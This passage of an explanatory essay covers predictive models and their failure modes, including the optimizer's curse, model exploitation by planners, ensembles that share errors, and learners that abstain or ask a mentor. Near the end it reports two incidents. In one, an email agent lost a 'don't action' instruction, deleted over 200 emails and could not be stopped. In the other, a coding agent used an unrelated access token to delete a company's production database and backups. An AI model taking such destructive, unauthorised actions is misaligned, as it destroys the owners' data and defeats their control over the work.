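With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for a probability of 50% is at most 7.5 percentage points. This limit shrinks as the agent gets better or handles deeper goals. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states. The method recovered a fairly accurate model, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

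The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If the true probability is 0.1%, the error can be up to 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the true probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions while treating the event as impossible. To bring the error below half the true probability, n would have to be about 8,900. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with limited goals need not learn about unlikely transitions, but these transitions may matter most to a learner facing irreversible errors.

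The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform its task perfectly even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities. Where a model exists, the theorem shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem's most important assumptions are that the world has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change, that the agent can observe it fully, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that they can't fully observe, provided that δ is below one half. It still assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other,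 which is Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of a world without traps.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover worlds with irreversible errors. Its proof has the walker take the same step 100 times, which is impossible if the first slip is fatal. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent that had to succeed without repeated attempts, "perhaps due to risk of death", would need a world model. This is plausible, but a world where the agent can die violates their assumption.

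A simpler argument does work for a fatal step. Suppose the walker can try to reach the far shore either by crossing the ice or by entering a lottery with a known chance of success, w. A walker who chooses well for every value of w will switch from the lottery to the ice when w drops to about the true chance of surviving the crossing. Their choices would then reveal that chance without anyone having to cross. An agent that is good at such choices must therefore have the right information about the ice, which it can't have learned from a fatal fall.

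## How errors in the model create new dangers

A wrong predictive model can leave a learner worse off than having no model. The learner may prepare for a disturbance that never comes. If it compares many plans, it may choose the one its model overrates most. It may rely on a forecast for a situation unlike any in its data, or it may avoid something harmless and so never learn that it is harmless. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

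### Expecting gravity in orbit

When the experimenters secretly switched off the backward pull in the standing-up experiment, all 20 people had to take a step because they had leaned against a pull that wasn't there. Astronauts have a similar problem for longer, because they arrive in orbit with a lifetime's experience of gravity.

In 2001, Joseph McIntyre and colleagues published an experiment in which astronauts on a space shuttle caught a ball moving down towards their hand. On Earth, such a ball would speed up, but in orbit it kept a constant speed of 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second. According to *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017), the astronauts started to move too early, as if they expected the ball to accelerate. They then reversed the rotation of their forearm, probably because they could see that the ball was late. The researchers had designed the task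 so that the astronauts always caught the ball.

We can estimate the size of such an error. A ball 14 cm from the hand and moving at 0.7 metres per second arrives in 0.2 seconds, but it would arrive in 0.11 seconds if gravity were speeding it up. At 2.7 metres per second, a ball 0.2 seconds away would arrive in 0.16 seconds under gravity, so the error is smaller for faster balls.

After 15 days in space, the astronauts moved more smoothly but still started too early. Jörges and López-Moliner explain this by treating gravity as a "strong prior", a belief so well supported by past experience that new evidence hardly changes it. For example, the brain might expect an acceleration of 9.8 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the visual estimate is zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the brain weights each by its reliability, the visual estimate gets about 1% of the weight and the combined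 estimate is still 9.7. These figures are invented, but people are poor at seeing acceleration. On Earth, the same weighting would keep visual errors from misleading them.

People can partly make up for a wrong prior without changing it. In virtual reality experiments by Zago and colleagues, which Jörges and López-Moliner also review, people on Earth tried to punch a ball that appeared to fall at a constant speed. They improved over the first five or six attempts and then stopped improving. The results fit an unchanged expectation of gravity, with people simply starting their punch later so that they had to predict less far ahead. (Critics pointed out that the real ball behind the screen was falling normally, which may have limited how much people could improve.)

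### Gripping too hard

Some wrong predictions cause errors in a safe direction. In *Grip Force Adjustments Reflect Prediction of Dynamic Consequences in Varying Gravitoinertial Fields* (2018), White, Thonnard and colleagues put seven men in a centrifuge that raised the force they felt in steps from 1 to 2.5 times normal gravity, then lowered it. The men knew the schedule, and they lifted a 130-gram object four times at each level.

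The table compares the first lift at each level with the last lift at the previous level. The "expected" column is based on a grip force of 1.5 times the object's weight, which is about the average force people used while holding it still.

| Change in gravity | Expected change in grip | Actual change in peak grip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1.5 g | +0.96 N | +2.39 N |
| 1.5 to 2 g | +0.96 N | +2.29 N |
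| 2 to 2.5 g | +0.96 N | +2.30 N |
| 2.5 to 2 g | −0.96 N | −1.12 N |
| 2 to 1.5 g | −0.96 N | +0.52 N |
| 1.5 to 1 g | −0.96 N | +0.81 N |

In two of the three steps down, the men gripped harder although the object had become lighter. White and colleagues suggest that the men combined a fairly good prediction of the new weight with a separate safety margin for an unfamiliar environment. The extra grip mostly disappeared after one lift, and nobody dropped the object. A safety margin works well here because gripping slightly too hard takes only a little extra effort.

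*Effect of Risks, Consequences, and Gravitational Priors on Sensorimotor Coordination* (Opsomer, Vandergooten and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 astronauts whose missions lasted five to six months. On Earth, people squeeze an object harder when lifting it than when lowering it (Euronews, 2026), but in weightlessness they have no reason to. After months in orbit, the astronauts' grip still showed the influence of gravity. Shortly after returning to Earth, they also showed signs of predicting loads wrongly.

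But their incomplete adaptation helped when they returned to Earth, where the prediction that had been wrong in orbit was correct again. The astronauts' grip recovered quickly when the team tested them a day after landing. Philippe Lefèvre, who led the research, told Scientific American that people readapt fast because they never fully adapt to weightlessness.

In weightlessness, the astronauts' grip depended on the object's kinetic energy as well as on the load. Opsomer and colleagues conclude that people account for both how likely a slip is and how much damage it could do.

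### Training for a slip and then tripping

A slip throws the body backwards and a trip throws it forwards, so leaning away from one danger can mean leaning towards the other. Bhatt, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation Training for Fall-Risk Reduction in Healthy Older Adults*, tested whether people who train for one become more vulnerable to the other. They gave 67 older adults 24 slips each and another 67 adults 24 trips each, and had 31 adults walk normally. Everyone wore a harness. After a 30-minute break, everyone experienced one slip and one trip.

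| Training | Fell on the slip | Fell on the trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 39% |
| 24 slips | 0% | 42% |
| 24 trips | 64% | 3% |

People who had trained on slips took shorter steps and kept their weight further forward, even before any disturbance. This should have made a trip more dangerous, yet they fell on the trip only slightly more often than untrained people, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Bhatt and colleagues think that better reactions, also learned from the slips, made up for the unhelpful posture. The posture may also have mattered little, since people's stability before a disturbance explained only 12% to 14% of the variation in their stability afterwards.

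The untrained group had only 31 people, so the study was too small to rule out real harm. By a rough calculation, the effect of slip training on trips could be anywhere from 18 percentage points fewer falls to 24 points more. But slip training prevented so many falls on slips that it would probably still be worthwhile. If it adds 3 percentage points to the risk of falling on a trip, it reduces falls overall as long as more than 5% of disturbances are slips. If it adds 24 points, that threshold rises to 30%.

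Interference from earlier practice is easier to see when people have no time to react. In *Repeated context-specific actions disrupt feedforward adjustments in motor commands*, Sager, Diamond and colleagues (2024) asked 30 younger and 30 older adults to lift a T-shaped object with a hidden weight on one side without letting it tilt. After one to five lifts, the experimenters moved the weight to the other side. The more lifts people had done before the change, the better they had become at them, and the worse they did on the first lift afterward. This happened in both age groups, even though a recorded voice announced the heavier side before every lift.

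### Misjudging one's own arm

A model of one's own body can also be wrong. In *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 12 Chinese astronauts made quick 12 cm reaches on a tablet before, during and after missions of three or six months. They moved more slowly in orbit, though their reactions were no slower than before. The hand reached a lower top speed relatively early in the movement, and small corrections followed. If the astronauts had slowed down to be careful, we would expect the whole movement to be stretched out evenly, with the top speed coming later.

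Zhang and colleagues conclude that the astronauts underestimated the mass of their arm and therefore pushed too weakly at the start. If they thought the arm was 30% lighter than it was, it would accelerate only 70% as fast as planned. In a simplified picture, it would travel about 8.4 cm of the 12 cm reach, and corrections based on feedback would have to cover the rest. The reaches were still accurate, but adaptation did not remove the bias.

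People with damage to the cerebellum often reach too far or not far enough, so a finger aimed at the nose may hit the cheek. Bhanpuri, Okamura and Bastian (2014), in *Predicting and correcting ataxia using a model of cerebellar function*, studied 10 patients and 11 healthy people whose arms were attached to a robotic frame. The patients' typical errors fitted a model in which the brain misjudges the arm's inertia, its resistance to changes in speed. The researchers produced similar errors in healthy people by applying forces to the arm. They also made patients' reaches more accurate by applying forces designed for each patient. This was possible because each patient's error was partly consistent, and consistent errors are easier to cancel than random ones.

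According to the review *The mystery of the cerebellum*, underestimating inertia makes patients overshoot, whereas in the results from orbit, the first push was too weak. Both can happen because a fast reach needs a push to start the arm and an opposite pull to stop it, and an arm that is heavier than expected resists both. In patients, the main problem may be the braking. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* (Cabaraux, Gandini and colleagues, 2020) reports that when patients quickly bend their elbow, the triceps, which has to stop the movement, does not prepare as it should.

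A biased model may be only part of the explanation. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve reaching*, had 11 patients and 11 healthy people follow an unpredictably moving dot. The patients responded as strongly as the healthy people but with a longer lag. A controller with a Smith predictor fitted the healthy people's movements, and the same controller without the predictor fitted the patients'. This suggests that the patients' prediction was missing, whereas Bhanpuri and colleagues' experiments suggest that patients predict wrongly. Both may be true, in different tasks or different patients.

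In all these cases, feedback limits the harm from a wrong prediction. Zimmet and colleagues improved patients' reaches by changing how a cursor showed the hand's movement, so that they could make better use of their intact feedback. Crevecoeur, McIntyre and colleagues (2010), in *Movement stability under uncertain internal models of dynamics*, argue that people need a distinct strategy to keep their movements stable when their predictions may be wrong.

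Feedback can correct an error only if there is time to use it. A reach in the orbital study took 300 to 400 milliseconds, which was long enough for a correction. But an animal that has prepared the wrong response to a trip may hit the ground before it can correct the mistake.

### Choosing the plan with the luckiest error

A planner is a program that uses a model to compare plans and pick the best. It creates a danger even if the model is right on average about every plan.

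1. Suppose all the plans are really worth 50 points. The model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is equally likely to be too high or too low.
2. The planner chooses the highest estimate. As the plans are equally good, that is the plan with the most flattering error.
3. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x standard deviations, the chance that all N errors are below x is Φ(x)ᴺ. With 10 plans, this is one half at x = 1.5. With 100 plans, it is one half at x = 2.5.

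| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan (standard deviations) | Average predicted value | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 54.2 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7 | 50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66.2 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 74.3 | 50 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. The row for three plans is their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*. The overestimate shrinks if some plans are clearly better than others, because luck then has less effect on which plan the planner chooses. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to some of their original figures.

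The overestimate does no harm if the planner has to choose one of these plans anyway. But suppose it also has a safe option with a known value of 55 points. With 10 plans to compare, it will usually turn down the safe option for a plan that is actually worth 50.

The effect is more dangerous when the planner also uses the model to judge safety, because checking more plans makes it more likely to find a dangerous one that the model rates as safe. Suppose all 1,000 candidate plans would wreck the robot, and the model wrongly rates one dangerous plan in 200 as safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan is rated safe rises from 0.5% when the planner checks a single plan to 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, when it checks all 1,000.

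A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Unfamiliar plans make this worse because the model's errors about them are larger. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the errors in their predicted scores have a standard deviation of 1 point for the 50 familiar plans and 5 points for the 50 unfamiliar ones. The planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan and overrate it by about 11 points. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, describes the same tendency to choose plans that the training data don't cover.

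*SAFER* also proves a limit on how much a planner can lose by trusting its model:

loss from choosing the wrong plan ≤ model's error about the chosen plan + model's error about the best plan

If the model overrates the chosen plan by 3 points and underrates the best one by 2, the planner loses at most 5 points, because it would have picked the best plan if the real gap had been any larger. So the model can be badly wrong about every other plan without affecting the choice. A better search can't fix the model's errors about these two plans.

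A standard correction is to move each estimate part of the way back towards the average. Suppose the plans' true values have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 50, and the model's errors also have a standard deviation of 5. Half of the variance in the estimates then comes from real differences between plans, so the planner should halve each estimate's distance from 50. The plan with the highest estimate out of 100 will have an estimate of about 67.7 and a corrected value of 58.9, which is its true value on average. The planner was right to choose it, because it beats the average plan by almost 9 points. The correction stops the planner from expecting too much, but if the errors are equally large for every plan, it doesn't change which plan comes first.

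*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula of this kind for AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the best. In one of its examples, a change makes the system one point worse, and the test's error has a standard deviation of one point. The change passes as an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the test error averages 1.53 points in its favour, so the harmful change appears to be an improvement of about half a point.

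### Planners that exploit learned models

AI researchers call this problem "model exploitation". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reports that the phrase became established after work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019, although the problem is older. Economists have long warned that a policy chosen with an estimated model can fail once people adapt to the policy.

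*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner trained inside a learned model to move a cube with a simulated robot arm. The model sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed it. The paper points out that improving the search could not fix this, because the planner was already doing what the model rewarded.

The researchers ran the planner in the conventional simulation, recorded its failures, and retrained first the model and then the planner. Success on the harder tasks rose from 66.6% to 84.8% with one type of model and from 83.4% to 88.6% with another. This is probably the best remedy when failures do little harm, because it corrects the errors that led the planner to fail. A learner facing irreversible errors can't use it in the real world, because it would have to fail first.

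A less demanding approach is to give the planner fewer chances to find an error. A short planning horizon does this and also limits how far errors grow. With three possible actions at each step, there are 59,049 possible plans for 10 steps but only 243 for five. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that carries out only the first actions of each plan before handing back control, and searches near the actions that an existing policy would choose. This reduces the exploitation of model errors but doesn't eliminate it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) argues, as its subtitle puts it, that world models are "better critics than optimizers". On this view, a learner should use its model mainly to judge plans proposed by another source, not to search freely for the plan the model rates highest.

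These restrictions have drawbacks. A planner with a short horizon can't account for dangers beyond it, and one that stays close to an existing policy can't find a much better plan that is very different from that policy.

Exploitation of model errors isn't severe in every system. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual rewards on a simulated balancing task, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners on a simulated navigation task. Every planner received fewer points than predicted, by 2.05 to 2.19 points for plans of 10 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 points for plans of 30. Some overestimation was expected from the way the model was trained, and the paper found no evidence that its main method exploited errors more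 than ordinary random search did.

A planner's own forecast is poor evidence of how well its plan will work. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends evaluating a policy on data that weren't used to choose it. This corrects the forecast but doesn't improve the policy. A survey in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) found that 21% of the papers it examined had set aside test data for their predictive model but never used those data to evaluate the policy.

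### Models that agree and are wrong together

Many safe exploration methods train several models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This works if the models' errors are independent, but models trained on similar data often make the same errors.

Suppose a car's true braking distance in metres is its speed in km/h, squared and divided by 200. The car has been tested only at 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h, and its distances were 2, 4.5, 8 and 12.5 m. We fit a straight line to all four results, and then four more lines that each leave out one result. The line through all four is never wrong by more than half a metre at the tested speeds. At 100 km/h, the five lines predict

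26 m, 29 m, 29.5 m, 30 m and 32 m

The true distance is 50 m. The models' estimates are fairly close to each other, but all of them are at least 17 m too short. A learner that accepts a plan only if it is safe in every model, like the race car in an earlier experiment, would accept a gap of 35 m and crash.

Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own:

error of model i = shared error + individual error of model i

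The spread between the models reveals only their individual errors. Adding more models of the same kind reduces the effect of those errors on the models' average but leaves the error they share unchanged. In the example, the shared error comes from assuming a straight line. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* similarly criticizes methods that plan for the worst case within a range of parameter values, because they assume that the model has the right form.

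Vista and GEM, the driving models that learned mostly from recordings without crashes, each predicted so few of the 100 collisions that both must have missed at least 79 of the same ones. Someone who took their agreement as reassurance would have been wrong in all of those cases.

Biological senses can mislead in unfamiliar conditions too. A plane flying in an arc can make its passengers briefly weightless, but just before that they feel heavier than normal. According to Jörges and López-Moliner, people on such flights expected falling objects to slow down and rising ones to speed up, as if gravity pulled upwards. This is probably because the balance organs in the inner ear send the same signal for a sudden loss of weight as they would for an upward pull.

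*RENEW* (2026) mentions a real accident in which a robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging them. The paper counts this as model exploitation, but it is probably better described as a failure in a situation that the car's model didn't cover. To repair such errors, the paper's method asks people to compare predictions and point out obviously impossible ones, concentrating on those the model is most uncertain about. This uses people's time efficiently, but it is likely to miss errors the model is confident about.

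The best protection is to measure how far a new situation is from the data, as well as how much the models disagree. Suppose the car's engineers assume only that each extra km/h adds at most 1 m to the braking distance. If the distance is 12.5 m at 50 km/h, it is at most 12.5 + 50 = 62.5 m at 100 km/h, which is a safe estimate. But the car has to leave more room than it needs, and the 1 m limit has to come from physics or another source outside the data. Using models with different assumptions also helps, if the engineers can think of the right ones.

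### Penalising uncertain predictions

Pessimistic planning tries to prevent both exploitation and false confidence by lowering the score of any plan whose outcome is uncertain:

score = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The number λ sets how pessimistic the planner is. The planner works as follows:

1. It predicts the reward for each plan with several models.
2. It measures the uncertainty, usually from how much the models disagree.
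3. It subtracts the penalty and chooses the plan with the highest remaining score.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| New and good | 14 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| New and bad | 16 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 3 |

Without a penalty, the planner chooses the bad new plan. With λ = 1 it chooses the good new plan, and with λ = 3 it stays with the familiar one. The right value of λ depends on how well the uncertainty reflects the model's real errors, which the learner may not know in advance. If all the models made the same mistake about the bad plan, the uncertainty for that plan might be only 0.5, and the planner would choose it even with λ = 3.

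### Caution that never gets corrected

At λ = 3, the learner in this example loses 4 points, and never trying the good new plan also creates a more lasting problem. It collects no data that would reduce the uncertainty, so it makes the same choice next time. The learner discovers when it has overrated a plan because it tries that plan, but it may never discover that it has underrated one.

An unlucky first attempt can have the same effect. Suppose a walker's usual route is worth 6 points, and an unfamiliar one is worth 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 from day to day. If the walker judges the new route by one trip, there is a 31% chance that it scores below 6 and they never try it again. The chance falls to 16% if they judge it by the average of four trips, and to about 2% with 16 trips. Trying an action several times before judging it is therefore a good remedy when the action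 is harmless, but not when any attempt could be fatal.

Some excessive caution fades quickly. The men in the centrifuge gripped too hard on their first lift, but they felt how heavy the object was and relaxed their grip on the next. Beringer and colleagues found that men who had slipped on oil still hadn't returned to their normal walk after at least 50 more walks on a clean floor. A walk that needs little friction works equally well on a floor with plenty of friction, so the walker gets little evidence that the floor is safe. The men may also have reasoned correctly that an experimenter who had oiled the floor once might do it again.

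This suggests that when two precautions give similar protection, a learner should prefer the one that still lets it observe the danger. For example, a walker who is unsure about the ice on a lake will eventually learn whether it is safe by keeping near the bank and drilling holes, but not by staying at home.

AI systems can have this problem too. A robot that relied on the retrained model from Xu and colleagues' tests, which rated nearly all successful actions as failures, would almost never try the actions that could show the model was wrong. SOOPER, the algorithm with a cautious backup policy, partly avoids this by giving the learner a bonus for visiting uncertain states. The bonus makes the learner spend time on states that may be useless, and it doesn't help with states too dangerous to approach. When an error would be fatal, a learner may be right to accept some caution that it can never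 correct.

### When a bad model is worse than none

Whether a bad model does harm depends on how much weight the learner gives it and what the learner would do without it. The effect of the weight is easiest to calculate for a learner that combines a prediction with a sensory report, as people probably do when they estimate the position of their body. Let s be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the senses, m the typical error of the model, including any bias, and w the weight the learner gives the model. If the two errors are independent,

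mean squared error of the combined estimate = w²m² + (1 − w)²s²

Without the model, the mean squared error is s². The model therefore helps only if

m²/s² < (2 − w)/w

| Weight given to the model | The model helps if its error is less than |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.4 times the sensory error |
| 25% | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times |

Even a model much less accurate than the senses helps at least slightly if the learner knows its true accuracy and weights it accordingly. A bad model does harm when the learner overestimates its accuracy. Zimmet and colleagues raise this possibility for cerebellar patients, whose predictions may worsen their sense of where the arm is.

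The comparison changes when the learner must act before it gets any feedback. Suppose, as before, that the walker gains 2 points by crossing the ice and loses 50 by falling through. Without a model, the walker stays on the shore and scores zero. If a model predicts that the ice will hold, and such forecasts are right 90% of the time, crossing scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3.2 points on average, so a walker who trusts the model does worse than one who has no model. Following these forecasts is better than staying on the shore only if they are right more than about 96% of the time.

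If the shore were on fire, the walker would have to cross somewhere. Say there are two routes and only one will hold. Without a model, the walker has a 50% chance of choosing the right one. A model that is right 60% of the time raises that chance to 60%. But if the shore were safe, the same model would be far too unreliable to justify leaving it.

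## Asking, abstaining and undoing as alternatives to prediction

A walker who can't tell whether the ice on a lake will hold can stay on the shore, ask someone who lives nearby, or cross with a rope around their waist and a friend holding the other end. If these options work without any forecast, irreversible errors don't force a learner to predict. But each option has drawbacks, and somebody still has to recognize that the crossing is dangerous.

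### Staying on the shore

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) analyses a learner that has nobody to ask. In each round, the learner observes a situation, described by n numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always scores zero. Committing means following a policy the learner already has, which can earn at most 1 point but lose any amount. The learner sees what committing earns only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

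Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy earns some reward in one completely familiar situation, and that its reward changes by at most L points per unit of distance between situations, where L is the Lipschitz constant.

They prove that a learner needs some caution. Suppose the distance from the familiar situation is 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing falls steadily with distance, a learner that always commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss from that round alone. Many standard algorithms start this way, by trying every action once. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing doesn't help, because the learner knows no more at the end of the wait. An infinite average distance is an extreme assumption, but the expected loss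 can still be very large when the average is finite.

Their other negative result shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose L is 2, the task lasts 1,000 rounds, and every situation is 1,000 units from the familiar one, where the policy earns 1 point. That far away, committing might always earn 1 point or always lose 1,999. As in the two-worlds argument, the learner can't tell which without committing. Committing even once risks losing 1,999 points, while never committing may mean missing out on 1,000. When the two cases are equally likely, every learner falls at least 500 points short of the best possible score on average, or half a point per round.

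Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows for a task of T rounds:

1. It draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius of ln T.
2. It divides the region into small cells, each with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. Outside the region, it always abstains.
4. Inside the region, it commits and keeps an average of the rewards in each cell.
5. It stops committing in a cell once the average is so low that neither chance nor differences within the cell could explain it.

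The safe exploration methods for robots act only if every outcome that the model allows is safe. This algorithm takes more risk inside its trusted region, where it commits until the evidence shows that committing is bad. The size of the region limits how much it can lose this way. If L is 2 and T is 1,000, the radius is 6.9, so one commitment loses at most about 14 points, which a learner with 1,000 rounds ahead of it can tolerate.

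Liaw and Plaut prove that, apart from constants, the expected regret grows no faster than

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (chance that a situation falls outside the region)

If the situations keep coming from the same distribution, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, though it may do so very slowly. With the constants set to 1, the first term is larger than T until T exceeds about 20 million, even if a single number describes each situation. Until then, the bound guarantees no more than a learner could get by always abstaining. If describing each situation takes more numbers, T has to be even larger.

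The model also has no strictly irreversible errors. Losing 1,000 points is ruinous in a task of 1,000 rounds but minor in one of a million, so any error becomes minor if the task is long enough. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest studying traps as a next step.

This learner needs less prediction than one that has to forecast what the ice will do. It needs to know how unfamiliar a situation is and how quickly things can get worse as unfamiliarity grows, and the algorithm must be given the value of L in advance. It also relies on the prediction that abstaining is safe. A walker on the shore can safely stay put, but a driverless car at full speed on a freeway has no equivalent option.

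### Asking someone who knows

A learner that can ask a mentor for help can do better. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider a learner that can either act in each round or ask a mentor, who then shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of causing catastrophe, and the learner never observes that chance. The goal is to survive all T rounds with nearly the same probability as the mentor would, while asking in a smaller and smaller share of the rounds.

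To reuse an answer in similar situations, the learner again relies on local generalization, which here means that

extra risk from reusing the mentor's action in another situation ≤ L × distance between the two situations

This assumption alone isn't enough. For example, a line of possible situations could be divided into 1,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of up to 1 in 2,000. The learner can't use an answer about one section to choose an action in the next. If it asks 100 questions in 100,000 rounds, it has to guess in at least 900 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. Its chance of surviving is less than 1 in 50,000, although the mentor would certainly survive.

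Asking one question in each of the 1,000 sections would solve this particular problem, and would take up only 1% of the rounds. But a world with 10,000 sections would require ten times as many questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner whose share of rounds spent asking shrinks towards zero, there is a world of this kind in which catastrophe is almost certain in the long run.

To escape this result, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of rules simple enough to learn from examples. One such family is "cross if the ice is at least so many centimetres thick", where the learner doesn't know the number. (For this family, the theorem also requires some randomness in which situations come up.) The algorithm works like this:

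1. It gives every rule in the family a weight.
2. In a few rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of each rule that disagrees with the answer.
3. In the other rounds, it picks a rule at random according to the weights and sees what action the rule recommends.
4. It looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor is known to have taken that action. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor.
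5. Otherwise, it takes the action.

Suppose the mentor has crossed ice 12 cm thick and refused to cross ice 6 cm thick, and the learner treats thicknesses within 1 cm as similar. At 11.5 cm, if the learner's rule recommends crossing, it crosses, because the mentor crossed ice of similar thickness. At 9 cm, the closest example of a safe crossing is on ice 3 cm thicker, so the learner asks. The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

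The number of questions keeps growing as long as the learner runs, but no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and slower-growing terms. The table omits them too, so it shows how the bound changes with the length of the task and is not a forecast for any real system.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Share of rounds with a question, 1 million rounds | Share, 1 trillion rounds |
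| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

A learner in a simple world soon has little need to ask, but in a complicated world it could keep asking about most of what it sees for an extremely long time without violating the guarantee.

In that work, every round presents a new situation whatever the learner did before, as long as no catastrophe has happened. Plaut and colleagues left open whether the approach would work where actions lead from one state to another and some can't be undone. In the later work on irreversible dynamics, they proved that a learner with a mentor and local generalization can earn high reward in such settings without resets, while both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than time.

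These guarantees only compare the learner with its mentor, so if the mentor would eventually walk onto thin ice, the learner may do the same. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use the system where no reliably safe mentor exists. The mentor also has to answer in time, and a walker who has already begun to slip cannot wait for advice. Liaw and Plaut point out that supplying a human supervisor for every AI system may become impractical.

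The mentor knows what actions lead to, so the learner doesn't need its own model of their consequences. But the learner does need to recognize when a situation is unlike the ones it has asked about. If it mistakes a dangerous situation for a familiar, safe one, it won't ask, which is as dangerous as false confidence in a forecast.

### An instruction that disappeared

A learner may fail to ask even when it has been told when to do so. In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest messages to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

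Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots Yue posted of her messages ordering the agent to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer hosting it.

The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long task no longer fits, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model continues with no record of it.

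The test inbox may have given Yue false reassurance. Her main inbox was larger, so it was more likely to produce a record long enough to need compaction. If the test inbox never triggered compaction, weeks of success with it would have shown only that the agent followed the instruction before losing it. Practising where errors do little harm helps only if the practice includes the conditions that cause the serious error.

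A more reliable design would keep the permission outside the agent. If the email program can't delete anything until the owner presses a button, compaction can't remove that rule. The designer still has to foresee which actions need approval. If every action needs it, the owner may start to approve requests without reading them.

### Making errors reversible

A friend holding a rope doesn't make the ice any thicker, but the walker can now survive falling through it. Engineers have several ways to do the same for actions on a computer:

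- **Backups.** A second copy of the data lets the owner restore whatever the agent deletes. The owner pays for the storage and loses any work done since the last copy.
- **Test copies.** The agent works on a copy of the system, and somebody checks the result before it affects the original. This takes time, and the copy may differ from the real system.
- **Delayed execution.** The system accepts a command to delete something but waits before carrying it out. If someone has a 50% chance of noticing a mistake each day, a three-day delay catches 87.5% of mistakes and a week catches over 99%. The delay is useless for an action such as braking, which has to happen at once.

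In April 2026, these protections failed at PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using, along with its volume-level backups. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

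The agent had been doing a routine task in a test copy when it ran into a problem with a password or key. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete production data. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that months of customer data disappeared.

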